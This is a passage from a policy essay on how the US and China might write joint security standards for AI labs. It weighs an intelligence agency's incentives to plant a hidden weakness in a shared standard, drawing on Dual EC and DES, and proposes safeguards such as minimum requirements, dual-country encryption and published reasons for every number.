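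The discussions would reveal secrets even if nobody planted a weakness in the standard. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. An honest expert can't help the rival without revealing something about what their own agency can do. If an American delegate insisted on stronger shielding against radio signals, for example, China might conclude that the NSA could pick up signals from Chinese labs, but if the delegate said nothing, those labs would get no help with the problem.

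The United States may also have more to lose, because its closed models are somewhat ahead. Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An agency that could read everything inside a rival's lab could narrow or widen that lead without training any models itself. A standard with a hidden weakness would be an easy way to get this access.

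Rivals already write security standards together in ISO, where delegates from other countries stopped the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers. A joint committee is more likely to notice a bad proposal if half its members expect one. Loke and Casper acknowledge that either side may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards", but they still favour starting joint work with open-weight models, because researchers anywhere can test those without relying on the other government's claims.

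The danger that a rival state will hide a weakness in a shared standard is greatest for components that experts can't fully inspect, such as chips and fixed constants. It is much smaller for a limit on outgoing data or a minimum time to copy a model's weights, because everyone can see which number makes theft harder.

### An agency's choice between a strong and a weak standard

How much an agency would gain from a weak common standard depends on what happens to its own labs. In the illustrative payoffs below, the strong standard counts as 0, access to the rival's labs adds 5, leaving the agency's own labs exposed subtracts 8, and giving them extra protection subtracts 1.

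| Standard | Rule for labs | What the labs do | Access to the rival | Cost at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Either rule | Follow the standard | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Weak | Must use exactly the standard | Follow the standard | +5 | −8 | **−3** |
| Weak | May privately exceed it | Only the home labs exceed it | +5 | −1 | **+4** |
| Weak | May privately exceed it | Both countries' labs exceed it | 0 | −1 | **−1** |

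If every lab must use exactly the common standard, the agency loses 3 by choosing the weak one, so it should support the strong one. If labs may exceed the standard, the agency can quietly tell its own country's labs to add protection. This reduces the harm at home from 8 to 1 and makes the weak standard attractive. But if the rival's labs also exceed the standard, the agency gets no access and still bears the burden of the extra protection.

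The agency has to guess how likely the rival's labs are to distrust the standard and exceed it. If that chance is *p*, the weak standard is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 1 to the agency on average, which is more than zero when *p* is below 80%. Freedom to exceed a standard therefore protects labs that distrust it, but it can also make an agency more eager to weaken the standard if the agency expects the rival's labs to do only what the text requires.

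A private warning would also be hard to deliver. If only half of the home labs acted on it, the average loss at home would be 4.5 instead of 1, and the weak standard would be worthwhile only if *p* were below 10%. If the agency warned more labs more forcefully, the rival would be more likely to hear about it. The agency could more easily protect only its own systems.

The table assumes that any skilled thief could exploit the weakness. If only the agency could exploit it, the home labs would seem safe even if they had to follow the weak standard exactly, so the agency would expect to gain almost 5. It would still have to consider the risk of someone else taking over its access, as happened in Juniper's firewalls. If the chance of that is *r*, the weak standard is worth 5 − 8*r* to the agency, which is positive until *r* reaches 62.5%.

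Different numbers would change these thresholds. An intelligence branch that cared little about American companies' losses would accept more risk than the branch that protects American systems. The table also leaves out the harm to both countries if terrorists stole a model from the rival's lab. Counting that harm would make a weak standard less attractive in every case.

### Terms for a joint text

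Agreeing on outcomes is the safest of the three approaches for defence against another state, because it gives the agencies the least to tamper with. A more detailed joint text makes sense for defence against criminals and terrorists, where the two states want much the same thing. If they write one, DES and Dual EC suggest some terms to insist on, though each has a drawback.

The standard should set minimum security requirements and never stop labs from exceeding them. A lab that must keep outgoing data below 250,000 bits a second, for example, can choose a limit of 10,000 if it is worried. The FIPS rule that required Dual EC's supplied points prevented implementers from choosing safer ones. A drawback of minimums is that many labs will treat them as targets and spend nothing more. People who want treaties to limit AI development also object that a lab that keeps out every spy can hide forbidden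 work. Any such treaty would need its own rules for letting inspectors in.

No control should require a component that only one state supplies or certifies. A joint standard could not sensibly require Chinese labs to use encryption devices certified by the NSA, or American labs to use devices certified in Beijing. It could instead require two layers of encryption, one approved by each country, with separate keys and separate random-number generators. As with hybrid encryption, neither country would have to trust the other's cipher. The second layer would double the equipment needed and create more opportunities for mistakes.

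Chips are the main difficulty with this term. AsiaOne reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese orders for it had been sparse. A Chinese lab that buys one depends on an American component whatever the standard requires. Banning such components would leave the lab with chips that Bessent considers many years behind. Negotiators would probably have to exempt chips, even though a hidden weakness would be hardest to find there.

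The drafters should publish a reason for every number. A limit of 250,000 bits a second, for example, is easier to judge if they explain that copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take a year. If models grew smaller, or a year came to seem too short, everyone would know to lower the limit. Nobody could have explained the choice of Q in Dual_EC_DRBG without either describing a safe way of generating it or admitting that someone might know *d*.

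Honest agencies will object that some reasons must stay secret, as the NSA did over the DES substitution tables. The text could let them propose a number without explanation if it clearly makes a control stricter, but require a public reason for any change that loosens one. That rule would not have worked for the DES tables, because outsiders could not tell which of two tables was stronger. It suits data limits, waiting times and the number of people who must approve an action. But a limit too strict for daily work could push labs into making exceptions that a thief could use.

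Publishing reasons also helps attackers. A thief who learns that the data limit accounts for a year of copying will look for another way to get the data out, and the reason for a shielding requirement may reveal how good the drafters think a spy's receiver is. But secrecy served the users of GEA-1 and TEA1 badly. A sensible compromise would be to publish the requirements and the reasoning but keep each lab's floor plans, staff lists and exact settings private. Criminals are the attackers most likely to benefit from the published part, since a major state could probably work out much of it already.

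Every edit should carry the name of the person who proposed it, their employer, and anyone who asked them to propose it. With this record, Kelsey would not have needed to email Johnson to find out where Dual EC's Q came from, and people could trace a late exception to its source. But if an intelligence officer proposed a fix for an obscure gap, the other side would learn that the officer's agency knew about it. Some officials would therefore send their suggestions through a company or a friendly academic. Knowing who proposed an edit also doesn't tell readers why, so the March 2007 change to Dual EC might have looked just as innocent with a name beside it.

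Finally, the states whose experts draft the standard should have to use it in their own most important labs. A state that added an ordinary weakness would then be exposed to it too. In the table, this turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 3, if the home labs can't secretly add protection. But the first term lets every lab exceed the minimum, so the two terms conflict. One solution is to require each state to tell the other when it instructs its labs to exceed a particular clause, though not why. Labs could still add protection on their own initiative.

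States would object that such a notice could point attackers to the weak clause before other labs had fixed it, and a state that had planted the weakness would not send one. The duty to use the standard would also not deter an agency that thought only it could exploit the flaw. For example, an agency that knew *d* could have used Dual EC itself with little fear. Only the ban on components from a single state would have kept Q out of the standard.
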